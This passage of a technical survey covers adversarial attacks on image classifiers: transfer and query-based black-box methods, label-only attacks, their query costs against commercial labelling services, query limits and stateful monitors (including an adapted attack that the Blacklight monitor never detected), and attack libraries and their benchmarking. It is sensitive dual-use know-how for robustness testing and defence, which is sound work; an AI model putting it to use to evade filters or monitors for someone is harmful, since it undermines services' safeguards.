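Papernot and colleagues found that the substitute's gradients were correlated with the target's, so a change that raises one network's loss tends to raise the other's. This correlation needs explaining, because the two networks have different weights.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and others, traces the cause to the training pictures. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. The paper calls these "non-robust features". If a fine texture is common in photographs of goldfish, two networks trained on similar photographs will both learn to use it, and adding that texture to a photograph of a garden will push both towards "goldfish".

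To test this, the researchers altered pictures until a network gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those labels. Nearly every label in this training set would look wrong to a person. The new network still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It must have learned something about the real classes from the perturbations, since the visible content of the pictures belonged to other classes.

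The experiment is good evidence that some perturbations contain useful features, but not that all of them do. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the real classes. He concluded that some adversarial examples are simply bugs. Sabour and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion, because their untrained network was easy to manipulate even though it had learned no features. The two positions are compatible if the feature explanation is limited to examples that transfer.

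Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that transfer is least reliable for targeted attacks. A change that stops two networks from classifying a terrier as a terrier may not make both classify it as a goldfish. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that success also falls when the substitute and the target have different architectures, such as a convolutional network and a transformer.

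Developers can also train a classifier on adversarial examples made using other models. Brendel and colleagues report that this defence held up against nearly every attack in a 2017 competition. It prepares a classifier for transferred examples, but its success is little evidence that it protects against an attacker who queries the classifier directly.

### Measuring the gradient with queries

An attacker who receives scores can measure the gradient instead of borrowing it from a substitute. The simplest way is to nudge one pixel value up and down by a small amount *h* and compare the loss *f* each time:

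slope for value *i* ≈ (*f*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *f*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)) ÷ 2*h*

Here *e*ᵢ is a picture with a 1 at value *i* and 0 everywhere else. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, two for each value. An attacker who only increases each value, and compares the classifier's answer with its answer for the unaltered picture, still needs 150,529 queries.

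*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) combined this method with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its target, Inception v3, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so estimating one full gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore estimates the gradient for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time and updates those. It also starts with a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which it enlarges to fit the picture, so it adjusts 3,072 values instead of 268,203. When progress slows, it moves to a finer grid and concentrates on the regions that have changed most. Even with such reductions, earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers needed on the order of millions of queries, according to Ilyas and colleagues.

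Another practical drawback of ZOO's nudges is that they are too small to register with a service that accepts only 8-bit files. Each nudge is 0.0001 on the scale from 0 to 1, about a fortieth of one step in such a file. Rounding would give both nudged pictures the same values, so the service would return the same scores for both.

### Random directions

Ilyas and colleagues nudged every value at once, using a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws a picture *u* of random noise, adds a small multiple σ of it to the image, subtracts the same multiple, and compares the two scores. The difference shows how steeply the score rises in the direction of *u*. Averaging over *n* such directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

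gradient ≈ (1 ÷ 2*n*σ) × sum of [*f*(*x* + σ*u*) − *f*(*x* − σ*u*)] · *u*

A related method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), moves each value up or down at random, always by the same amount. It also takes two queries per direction, however many pixels the picture has.

The estimate is very rough because it uses only 50 directions for 150,528 values. On the linear classifier from the first section, NES would get about 50.7% of the signs right after 100 queries. Moving every value by 1/255 would then change the score by about 0.086, compared with 5.9 for entirely correct signs and about 0.015 for random ones. The change is small, but it almost always goes the right way. Over many steps, the useful part of the estimates adds up and the noise partly cancels.

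Ilyas and colleagues fed these estimates to PGD and attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 of 255 steps. The attack reached the target for 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. Estimating a single gradient one value at a time would take about 46 times as many queries for this network.

The attack needed more queries when the classifier returned fewer scores. When the classifier returned only its top label and that label's score, the attack started from a picture of the target class and gradually blended in the original. It succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the classifier returned only a label, the attack sent many noisy copies of each picture and used the share that kept the target label in place of a score. It succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

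One commercial filter at the time charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At $2.40, the median attack using full scores would have cost about $22, and the median attack using only labels would have cost about $6,500.

NES also works better on some networks than on others. *NATTACK* (2019) suggests that its estimates become unstable when a network's output is not smooth.

### Square Attack

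An attacker who can see the classifier's scores also does not need a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses trial and error. Its ℓ∞ version picks a square at a random position, changes the values inside it by the full budget, up or down, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The loss is the true class's score minus the highest other score (*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, 2024), so it turns negative when the decision becomes wrong. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022), so the early tries make coarse changes and the later ones refine them.

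Square patches suit convolutional networks, which process neighbouring pixels together. Changing all the pixels in a patch in the same way can trigger a response, while independent changes to single pixels largely cancel out, as random noise does. On ImageNet, when any wrong label counted as a success, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier ℓ∞ attack of its kind.

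On some standard benchmarks, Square Attack also beat white-box attacks, which means that those gradient-based attacks failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Because Square Attack never uses a gradient, gradient masking doesn't stop it.

### Working from labels alone

When an attacker sees only the classifier's labels, most queries reveal nothing. If a photograph of a garden is changed slightly, the classifier will almost always label it "garden" again. Small changes alter the label only near a decision boundary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the attack therefore has to restrict its search to that narrow region.

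The attacker can find a boundary with a few queries by blending the garden photograph with one that already gets the wanted label, such as a photograph of a goldfish. At 0% goldfish the classifier returns "garden", and at 100% it returns "goldfish", so the label must change somewhere in between. If the half-and-half blend gets "goldfish", the attacker tries 25%, and otherwise 75%. Each query halves the interval, so 10 queries locate a boundary to one part in 1,024. The blended picture may still show an obvious fish, and the attacker uses nearly all the remaining queries to remove it.

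Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack uses a random walk to reduce the difference between the altered picture and the original. Each step makes a small move in a random direction that keeps the picture's distance from the original, then a small move towards the original. If the picture loses the label the attacker wants, the attack undoes the move. It adjusts the size of the random moves so that about half of them keep that label, which suggests that the classifier's decision boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

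On three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack's median untargeted perturbation was smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's and larger than DeepFool's. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per picture to converge. The Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, and DeepFool used a total of 44 passes. The Boundary Attack's changes become barely visible long before it converges. In one example, it gradually turned a picture of a Dalmatian into a tiger cat that the network still classified as a Dalmatian, and no trace of the dog was visible after about 10,000 queries.

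Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation. FGSM failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack found perturbations only 1.1 times as long as those for the ordinary network on MNIST and 1.5 times as long on CIFAR-10.

### Estimating the boundary's direction

The Boundary Attack learns nothing from a rejected move except that it failed. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected moves as well. Each round has three stages:

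1. Bisect between the current picture and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Send slightly nudged copies of the boundary picture. Add up the nudges that keep the wanted label and subtract those that lose it. The total points roughly straight into the region of the wanted label.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the picture gets the wanted label.

The step moves the picture away from the boundary so that the next bisection can bring it closer to the original. For a 224 by 224 colour picture and the ℓ2 norm, the recommended precision is far finer than one part in 1,024 and takes 26 queries per bisection. Stage 2 uses the most queries, with 100 nudges in the first round and 100 × √*t* in round *t*. A limit of 1,000 queries therefore allows about five rounds.

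The table gives the median ℓ2 distance that the two attacks reached against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures. The usual ℓ2 budget for ImageNet is 3.0.

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

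HopSkipJump brought the perturbation within the usual budget in 5,000 queries when any wrong label would do. With a chosen target label, the perturbation was still more than three times the budget after 20,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can leave the attack stuck in a poor part of the decision boundary.

### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

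Recent ℓ∞ attacks have reduced the number of queries needed for an untargeted attack from thousands to hundreds or fewer. Several build on RayS, which changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches only for whether to raise or lower each one. FGSM's perturbation has the same form, so RayS is in effect guessing the signs of the gradient. RayS flips the signs in one half of the image, then the other half, then in quarters and so on, and keeps each flip that shortens the distance to the decision boundary.

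RayS has to bisect to compare two patterns. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of this by trying both at the same distance. If only one changes the label, that one is better, and the attacker doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly. Another line of work, including *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), uses a substitute model's gradients to suggest directions and the target's labels to check them.

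Liu and colleagues' DPAttack improves the starting pattern by shaping its initial noise to match the frequencies that vary most in the picture, which requires no queries. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along this first pattern was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for ordinary random noise and 0.533 for RayS's starting pattern. The attack then flips whole runs of identical signs, which reduces about 150,000 separate choices to between 6,000 and 20,000.

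The next table shows the share of 200 ImageNet pictures that each attack made ResNet-50 mislabel, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% |

The HopSkipJump row probably understates how well the attack works. Liu and colleagues report 21% success after 5,000 queries, but in the original HopSkipJump paper the median ℓ∞ distance after that many queries was 0.017, so more than half of the pictures were within 0.05. The newer attacks' lead over RayS and ADBA is more informative than their lead over HopSkipJump. The budget of 0.05 is also about three times the usual 4/255.

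At the same budget, DPAttack also changed the top label on every picture tested against Google's and Imagga's commercial labelling services, on 90% against Baidu's and on 75% against Tencent's, with about 20 queries per success. It was much less effective on adversarially trained networks, succeeding on about half of the ImageNet pictures and a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures within 1,000 queries.

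Making a classifier give a chosen label is still hard. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes the signs of the difference between the original and a picture of the target class, and uses one query to test a point along that direction. If the test fails, it rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the target picture and tries again. With one target picture, it succeeded on 24.6% of ImageNet pictures within 1,000 queries and on 40.2% within 5,000, more than any of the five attacks in the comparison. These figures are for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, or 51 of 255 steps, nearly thirteen times the usual one. Using 30 target pictures raised success at 5,000 queries to 77.4%. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.03, the attack succeeded on 81.0% of pictures against an ordinary network and 5.7% against an adversarially trained one.

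### Query limits and monitoring

A limit on queries per minute mostly delays an attacker. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. At that rate, an attacker could send 20,000 queries in 11 minutes, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million in 11 hours, and the 2.7 million used by Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack in 25 hours. A limit on total queries is more effective, provided the attacker can't open more accounts. A cap of 1,000 would have prevented most of the attacks of 2017 to 2019 from producing an image close to the original. It would do little to stop DPAttack when the attacker accepts any wrong label, but it still obstructs targeted attacks.

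Hiding a classifier's scores also protects it less than it once did. In 2018, hiding them multiplied the number of queries a targeted attack needed by more than 200, but the untargeted attacks of 2026 use only labels.

A service can also look for signs of an attack, since all of these methods send many nearly identical pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a monitor that stores earlier queries, and tests it against attackers who know about it and disguise their queries. Each disguised version of NES could use up to 5 million queries and triggered at least 100 detections on average.

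Liu and colleagues' results are less encouraging for defenders, because they show that a monitor can detect most attacks and still miss one designed to avoid it. They tested Blacklight, which compares fingerprints of recent queries, against attacks of up to 100 queries. It detected five of six rival attacks in every run and the sixth in 95% of runs, on average within the first 11 queries. It also detected the standard DPAttack in more than three quarters of runs. But it never detected a version of DPAttack adapted to avoid it, which still changed the label on more than 40% of pictures.

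Query limits and monitoring do little to stop transfer attacks, because the attacker prepares the image elsewhere and submits it once. They also do not help when the classifier runs on the user's own device, where nobody else can count the queries.

Inspecting each picture separately could catch a transferred example. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses CLIP to compare each incoming picture with ten captions, such as "An image with noise", and flags unusual scores. The detector needs 200 clean pictures for calibration and no access to the classifier. A simpler version, which measures how far a picture has moved in CLIP's internal space, separated FGSM pictures from clean ones with a score of 93.87, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 85.36 for Square Attack but only about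 66 for two minimum-norm attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker who knows about such a detector can include its score in the loss and try to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

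## The software libraries and how to choose among them

Several free Python libraries contain PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and Square Attack, so a tester only has to supply a classifier, some images and a few settings. But two libraries' versions of the same attack can differ greatly in strength, and a weak version makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

### CleverHans

Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, and Nicolas Papernot, then at Pennsylvania State University, created CleverHans in 2016. *Breaking things is easy* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2016) describes it as an open-source library for benchmarking how vulnerable machine learning models are to adversarial examples. The library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up the answers from people's behaviour. Its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* page, compares the horse to programs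 that score highly on familiar test data without understanding the task.

*cleverhans v0.1* (Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) describes two purposes for the CleverHans library. The first is adversarial training. A developer passes an attack to the library's training function, which minimises the average of the loss on the original images and the loss on adversarial versions of them. The second is to make published results comparable. If one group reports 70% accuracy under attack and another reports 50%, but each wrote its own attack, a reader can't tell whether the first group has the more robust model or just the weaker attack.

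High accuracy on a CleverHans benchmark does not necessarily mean that a model is robust, contrary to the claim in the same report. Version 0.1 contained only one attack, FGSM, and a network that resists FGSM may have no defence against a stronger attack, as Carlini and Wagner found with distilled networks. Shared code rules out differences in implementation as the reason two results differ, but the attack must still be strong enough to test robustness. The report's own formula for FGSM could cause such a difference, because as printed it adds the gradient instead of the gradient's sign, and a programmer who followed it would build a different attack.

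Goodfellow and colleagues ask researchers who use CleverHans to report its version number, the attack and every setting. Their sample sentence gives version 0.1.0, FGSM, an ε of 0.3 and an accuracy of 71.3%. Researchers comparing a new model with an older publication should use the version from that publication, and everyone else should use the latest release. Researchers also have to describe how they prepared their images, because CleverHans does not supply test data or preprocessing.

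In most software, a bug fix changes only the last of the three version numbers. In CleverHans, a fix that alters benchmark results changes the first number, because the developers treat it like a change to the interface. Results should therefore be comparable between versions 2.0 and 2.1, but may not be between 2.1 and 3.0.

Early versions of the package ran on the numerical libraries TensorFlow and Theano. Version 4.0.0 dropped TensorFlow 1 and supports PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2. In a notice preserved on Ecosyste.ms, the developers said the package would return to its "initial principle" of providing reference attacks for benchmarks.

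The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto now maintains CleverHans, but development has nearly stopped. The latest version, 4.0.0, dates from July 2021, according to DepScope's *cleverhans* page. Ecosyste.ms counts 2,476 changes to the code by 130 people. Goodfellow, Papernot and Carlini made more than half of them, and no one made any in the most recent year it covers. The documentation still describes the library as "under continual development", although the developers test it with PyTorch 1.7 and Python 3.6, both long out of date. CleverHans remains useful for reproducing older results and as example code.

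### The alternatives

Foolbox, from the Bethge Lab, works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. DepScope lists 3.3.4 as Foolbox's latest version, and code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* page showed in June 2026 that this release was more than two years old. The developers test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* page.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the widest scope. IBM started it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page. Besides making adversarial examples, it can corrupt training data, copy a model through queries and test whether a model leaks private training data. It supports tables, audio and video as well as images, and works with non-neural tools such as scikit-learn and XGBoost, according to IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19* page. The next version removed support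 for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks that existed only for them, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* notice, so reproducing a result from one of those attacks requires an older version.

pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page dates ART's latest version to July 2025 and counts 27,716 downloads in 30 days. That figure includes automated downloads by testing systems, so it says little about the number of users. Over a quarter, about 37% of downloads were of older versions. A paper that reports only "we used ART" therefore doesn't identify the code.

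Torchattacks works only with PyTorch. Its documentation, *torchattacks*, lists 37 attacks and baselines, many of them variants of FGSM and PGD. Piwheels' *torchattacks* page dates the latest release to October 2023. Torchattack, without the final "s", is a separate package that focuses on transfer attacks, and PyPI lists a release from December 2025.

AdvLib is a PyTorch collection by Jérôme Rony, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the DDN attack. AdvLib's latest release was in October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. DeepRobust is a PyTorch library for both images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as users and their contacts), according to DepScope's *deeprobust* page.

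| Library | Frameworks | Attacks covered | Latest release listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow 2 | Reference versions of standard attacks, including FGSM and PGD | 4.0.0, July 2021 |
| Foolbox | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, including BIM, DDN and FMN | 3.3.4, over two years old in June 2026 |
| ART | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others | Adversarial examples, corrupted training data, model copying, privacy | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
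| Torchattacks | PyTorch | FGSM and PGD variants, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, Square Attack | 3.5.1, October 2023 |
| AdvLib | PyTorch | White-box attacks in all four norms, including APGD, DDN and FMN | 0.2.2, October 2024 |
| DeepRobust | PyTorch | Attacks and defences for images and graphs | 0.2.11, July 2024 |
| torchattack | PyTorch | Mainly transfer attacks | 1.7.2, December 2025 |
| Auto-ART | PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn | 53 attacks, including some on language models and AI agents | First described in 2026 |

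A library that nobody maintains may fail with a current version of PyTorch, and nobody will fix the errors that users find. An old release date alone is not a defect, though, since the formula for PGD hasn't changed.

Auto-ART, by the independent researcher Talluri, screens a model before attacking it, to save computing time. One screening score measures how far apart the network places images of different classes, compared with images of the same class. Computing this score took about 12 seconds of processor time per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack. Across ten CIFAR-10 models, the score and AutoAttack's results put 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order. However, Talluri set the score's thresholds on the same ten models, all from a leaderboard of defended networks. An undefended network may also keep its classes well apart on clean images, so a high score can't replace an attack.

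Auto-ART also tries to detect gradient masking, in which a model's gradients make attacks fail even though the model isn't robust. It mainly checks the average length of the loss gradient and raises a warning when that length exceeds 0.1. Defensive distillation masked gradients by making them vanish, so this check alone would miss it. Auto-ART also compares white-box with black-box attacks and tests how much noise disturbs the gradient.

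### From a classifier to altered images

A call to one of these libraries takes only a few lines of code. Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*, list the settings of PGD in ART, which works like this:

1. The user wraps the classifier in an object that ART calls an estimator. The wrapper gives every attack the same way to ask for scores and gradients, whichever framework the classifier uses.
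2. The user creates the attack and sets the norm, ε, the step size, the number of iterations and the number of random starting points. Another setting makes the attack targeted.
3. The user passes in a batch of images, with the chosen labels if the attack is targeted. The library then runs PGD's iterations, each with one forward and one backward pass through the classifier.
4. The library returns the altered images in the same format as the originals. The user runs the classifier on them and counts the changed decisions.

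With 100 iterations and five starting points, the attack can take 500 forward and 500 backward passes per image. A user who asked for "PGD" may not notice the extra computation, but it matters when comparing attacks.

The default settings need checking. ART's PGD defaults to an ε of 0.3 and a step of 0.1, for pixel values between 0 and 1. An ε of 0.3 is common for MNIST, but it is 19 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Ahmed and colleagues found that the defaults left plainly visible noise in photographs of roads. By default, the attack also uses no random starting points, so it begins at the original image and, under ℓ∞, is the same as BIM.

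Users should also check which label an untargeted attack moves away from. In Ahmed and colleagues' formula for untargeted FGSM, it is the label the classifier chose, which isn't always the true one. If the classifier already mistakes a terrier for a wolf, moving the image away from "wolf" may correct the mistake. Users should therefore supply the true labels or leave out misclassified images.

### What the user still has to get right

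The user has to tell the library whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. If the images run to 255 and the user sets ε to 8/255, each value can move by only 0.03 of one step, and the attack will achieve almost nothing. According to Safety CLI's record of Foolbox releases, Foolbox attacks have checked since version 3.3.3 that the images lie within the range the user declared. This catches values up to 255 when the declared range is 0 to 1, but not the reverse mistake, because every number between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 255.

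Normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, belongs inside the wrapped model. The attack can then work on ordinary pixel values, and its gradient passes back through the normalisation. Goodfellow gave the same advice in 2018 when a user asked about preprocessing on the *cleverhans dev* mailing list on Google Groups, and he suggested writing a model that wraps another model.

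If the user normalises the image before the attack, ε has the wrong scale, and clipping can ruin the image. A library that clips ResNet-50's normalised red values to between 0 and 1 turns every red value below 0.485 on the original scale into 0.485 and every value above 0.714 into 0.714. The image loses most of its contrast, and that alone may make the classifier fail.

The classifier also has to be in evaluation mode, because some layers behave differently during training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen activations, and batch normalisation rescales activations according to the other images in the batch. A newly built PyTorch network is in training mode until the user changes it. If the user forgets, the classifier's decision on an image can depend on chance and on the rest of the batch, and an altered image that fooled the classifier during the attack may not fool it when the user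 tests the image alone.

Two quick measurements detect most of these mistakes. The wrapped classifier's accuracy on unaltered images should match its published accuracy; a mismatch reveals faulty normalisation and often the wrong mode. Under ℓ∞, the largest difference between the original and returned images should be close to ε and never above it.

Loading another person's classifier also carries a conventional security risk. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry describes a flaw in an ART component that loads model weights without PyTorch's weights-only restriction. A malicious model file can therefore run any code on the tester's machine. Testers should load models from strangers in isolation, with that restriction switched on.

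### AttackBench and the strength of each version

An attack in a library may be a poor one even when its settings are correct. DeepSec (2019), an early attempt at a common testing platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences, had this problem. In a critique the same year, Nicholas Carlini objected that some of its implementations were wrong and made the attacks look much weaker than they were. He also objected that it generated its adversarial examples on undefended models and averaged the results over attacks. If a defence keeps 90% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another, the average is 45%, but an attacker will use the second attack.

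*AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, taken from CleverHans, Foolbox, ART, Torchattacks, AdvLib, DeepRobust and the original researchers' code. The targets were nine models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Two had no defence, and the others included adversarially trained networks, a network with a certified defence and one that obscures its gradients. The researchers ran all 102 implementations on the five CIFAR-10 models (510 experiments) and 35 of them on the four ImageNet models (140 experiments).

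Cinà and colleagues limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. To enforce the limit without editing the attack code, they wrapped each model in a program that counts the passes and, once the limit is reached, returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero. The attack can keep running, but it gets no new information about the model. The wrapper also stores the best adversarial example found so far, so an attack is not penalized for returning a worse one at the end.

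To score the attacks, the researchers first built an ideal attack from all the results by taking, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation had found. They then compared areas under the curves of robust accuracy against ε. Writing ρ for the model's accuracy on clean images, ε₀ for the point where the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero, and *A* for an area up to ε₀, the score is:

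optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − *A* of the tested attack) ÷ (ρ·ε₀ − *A* of the ideal attack)

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the smallest perturbations found have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ε₀ is 4, and the ideal area is the average size, 2.5. If one attack finds perturbations of sizes 1, 3, 4 and 4, its area is 3 and its optimality is (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2.5), or 67%. An attack that found nothing would score 0%. The published scores are averages over the models for each dataset.

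The table shows the best and worst implementation in each norm on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, original code, 98.4% | PDPGD in AdvLib, 39.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD in AdvLib, 93.2% | APGD in ART, 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | DDN in AdvLib and Foolbox, and APGD, 92.9% | BIM in ART, 22.6% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD aimed at several classes, original code, 97.6% | Brendel-Bethge attack in Foolbox, 32.0% |

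PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that treats minimising the distance and causing a misclassification as separate parts of the optimisation. It ranks first under ℓ1 and last under ℓ0, so an attack's name alone isn't enough to predict its strength. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary towards the original image, succeeded on only 43% of images under ℓ∞ in Foolbox. A working attack should succeed on every image when the size of the change is unlimited, so this figure suggests a fault in how the attack ran.

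APGD under ℓ1 is the clearest case of one algorithm getting very different scores in two implementations, with 90.9% for the original code and 25.6% for ART's version. The researchers found in the code that ART restarts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts once. AttackBench takes up to ten runs to search for the smallest perturbation budget at which APGD succeeds, and ten runs of 100 iterations use all 2,000 passes that the benchmark allows. With five starts per run, two runs can use up that allowance before the search reaches small budgets.

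The low score therefore results from a default setting combined with AttackBench's limit. The extra starts do no harm, and may help, when a tester runs ART's APGD at one ε with no limit on passes. For finding the smallest perturbation within a fixed computing time, one start is the better setting.

The original code isn't always best either. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97% under ℓ∞, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss by default. The choice of loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In Croce and Hein's tests, switching APGD between these losses changed average robust accuracy by only about five percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the original APGD also did about as well as AdvLib's.

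Some implementations also run unnecessary backward passes. ART's DeepFool used about five backward passes for each forward pass, while Foolbox's used one. Some implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough.

Cinà and colleagues describe three coding errors. The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start. DeepFool in Torchattacks fails on a batch in which an image's label equals the number of classes, and FMN in Foolbox can crash under ℓ0 when it projects the perturbation. Errors that don't cause a crash are harder to notice. According to Safety CLI, Foolbox's AdamPGD attack didn't use the Adam optimiser, after which it is named, until version 3.3.3.

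Nearly all of the strongest attacks rescaled or projected the gradient, so that its length didn't determine how far the image moved. None used a fixed step size, and most reduced the step as the attack went on. Only a few used momentum or optimisers such as Adam. These features fit the earlier results on PGD's fixed step size and on cross-entropy.

Cinà, Pintor and Rony, who worked on AttackBench, have a stake in some of its winners. They helped to create σ-zero, FMN and DDN respectively, and Rony wrote AdvLib. AttackBench scores every attack by the same rule, its code is public, and APGD, which an outside group created, also ranks near the top. Still, the 2,000-pass limit and the choice of models could favour some designs over others, so a comparison by another group would be useful. The benchmark also used default settings and tested only untargeted attacks, so it doesn't show how well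 each library could perform with expert tuning or which is best for making a classifier output a chosen label.

### Which library to use

AdvLib is a reasonable first choice for a white-box test of a PyTorch classifier, because it has strong versions of APGD, DDN and FMN. It is the only one of the six libraries that accepts a separate ε for each image in a batch, which speeds up the search for the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds. σ-zero's original code did best for ℓ0 attacks. Foolbox suits a classifier in JAX or TensorFlow, and its DDN matched AdvLib's. ART is the practical choice for models outside deep learning, for audio or tables, and for tests that also cover training data or privacy.

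No single implementation reached 100% on AttackBench's average scores, so running two good attacks and keeping the better result for each image is safer than relying on one. Standard combinations such as AutoAttack do this automatically. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues warn against trusting ready-made attacks without validating them, especially when safety or regulation is involved. A simple check is to run the chosen attack on a public model with known robust accuracy. If the attack leaves that model with 60% accuracy where others report 45%, the tester should fix the attack before using it elsewhere.

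### How much skill an attack now takes

Ahmed and colleagues, who work in a responsible-AI office at the IT company Infosys, ran their own experiments on DETR, a network that finds objects in pictures. They used the attacks in ART, so they didn't have to write any. With an ε of 0.1, FGSM succeeded on 99 of 100 road photographs, and PGD and BIM succeeded on all of them. That ε was more than six times the usual ImageNet budget, however, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work with smaller changes.

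Their comparison of the attacks is less reliable. They call BIM slightly stealthier than PGD because its average change was 0.058 instead of 0.064. But both attacks used the same ε and started from the original image, so the runs differed mainly in step size, which was 0.05 for BIM and 0.1 for PGD. They also reduced FGSM's step setting from 0.1 to 0.0005. ART accepted the new value but didn't use it because, according to their own list of settings, it matters only when FGSM searches for the smallest change, and they had switched that search off.

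The CleverHans mailing list shows where beginners got stuck. Of the 30 newest threads on Google Groups, one user started ten between October and December 2018. The questions included how to see a perturbation, whether the ε values were fixed in the code and whether an attack was targeted. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the library, took part in nine of those threads. The user had working attack code from the start but still needed his help to understand the results. The libraries make it easy for students to see an adversarial example, but students still have to learn the concepts.

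Testers gain more from these libraries than attackers do, because they can run a dozen attacks in the time it once took to program one. They are also at greater risk from a faulty library. If the software fails, an attacker can see that the label hasn't changed and try something else, but a tester sees the high robust accuracy that the classifier's developer hoped for and may stop there. Lowering the skill needed to run a test can therefore lead to more bad tests as well as more good ones.

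The libraries save attackers the programming but don't give them access to a private filter's weights. An attacker without the weights can use a substitute model instead. An early version of Torchattacks included a demonstration of this, described on its PyPI page, in which the user makes adversarial images on one CIFAR-10 model, saves them and tries them on another. Running the demonstration takes little skill, but finding a substitute that works against a particular filter takes more. AI agents that write and correct code may reduce that work.

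If an attacker has the classifier's weights, for instance because they are free to download, the libraries remove most of the difficulty. Someone who can follow a tutorial can then run the same attacks as a specialist and check each result by looking at the label the classifier returns.

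## Telling a robust classifier from a failed attack

When an attack leaves a classifier's label unchanged, the classifier may be robust or the attack may have been too weak. One successful image refutes a claim of robustness, but failed attacks can't prove it, because the claim covers every attack that anyone might try.

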